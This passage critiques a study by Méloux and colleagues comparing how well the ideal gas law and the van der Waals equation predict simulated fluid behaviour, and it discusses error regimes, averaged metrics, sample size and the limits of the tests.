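The same law can be nearly perfect in one regime and useless in another. The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation both had errors close to 1 in predicting pressure at densities above 0.45, and about 0.8 at temperatures below 1, where the particles cluster together. A temperature of 3.42 favours the ideal gas law because the effects of attraction and repulsion between particles cancel out. The ideal gas law had its lowest error at temperatures between 3.25 and 3.75, while the van der Waals equation had its lowest at about 2.5.

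The report must also describe the set of interventions, since CAE is an average over them. If half of the tests were at a density of 0.05 and half were above 0.45, the ideal gas law's CAE would be about 0.51, which would not describe its performance in either range. The report must also state the direction of prediction, because it determines which law performs better.

With only 10 samples, the general-purpose margin of error for scores between 0 and 1 is 0.43. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, but without error bars a reader can't tell whether the difference of 0.0096 between the two laws' pressure errors is due to chance. A better comparison would test both laws on the same simulated runs and report the average difference with its margin of error.

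Méloux and colleagues had no unmapped variables to disturb, because they excluded the particles' positions and velocities from the abstraction map. Their tests out of equilibrium partly make up for this, because they use unusual arrangements or motions of the particles. In these tests, both laws had errors of 0.54 to 0.59 in all three directions, so the claim has to be limited to equilibrium.

The van der Waals equation's advantage at higher densities is better evidence for it than the low-density table is. The researchers had calibrated the equation's two constants to the same kind of fluid at a temperature of about 3.42, which helped it somewhat.
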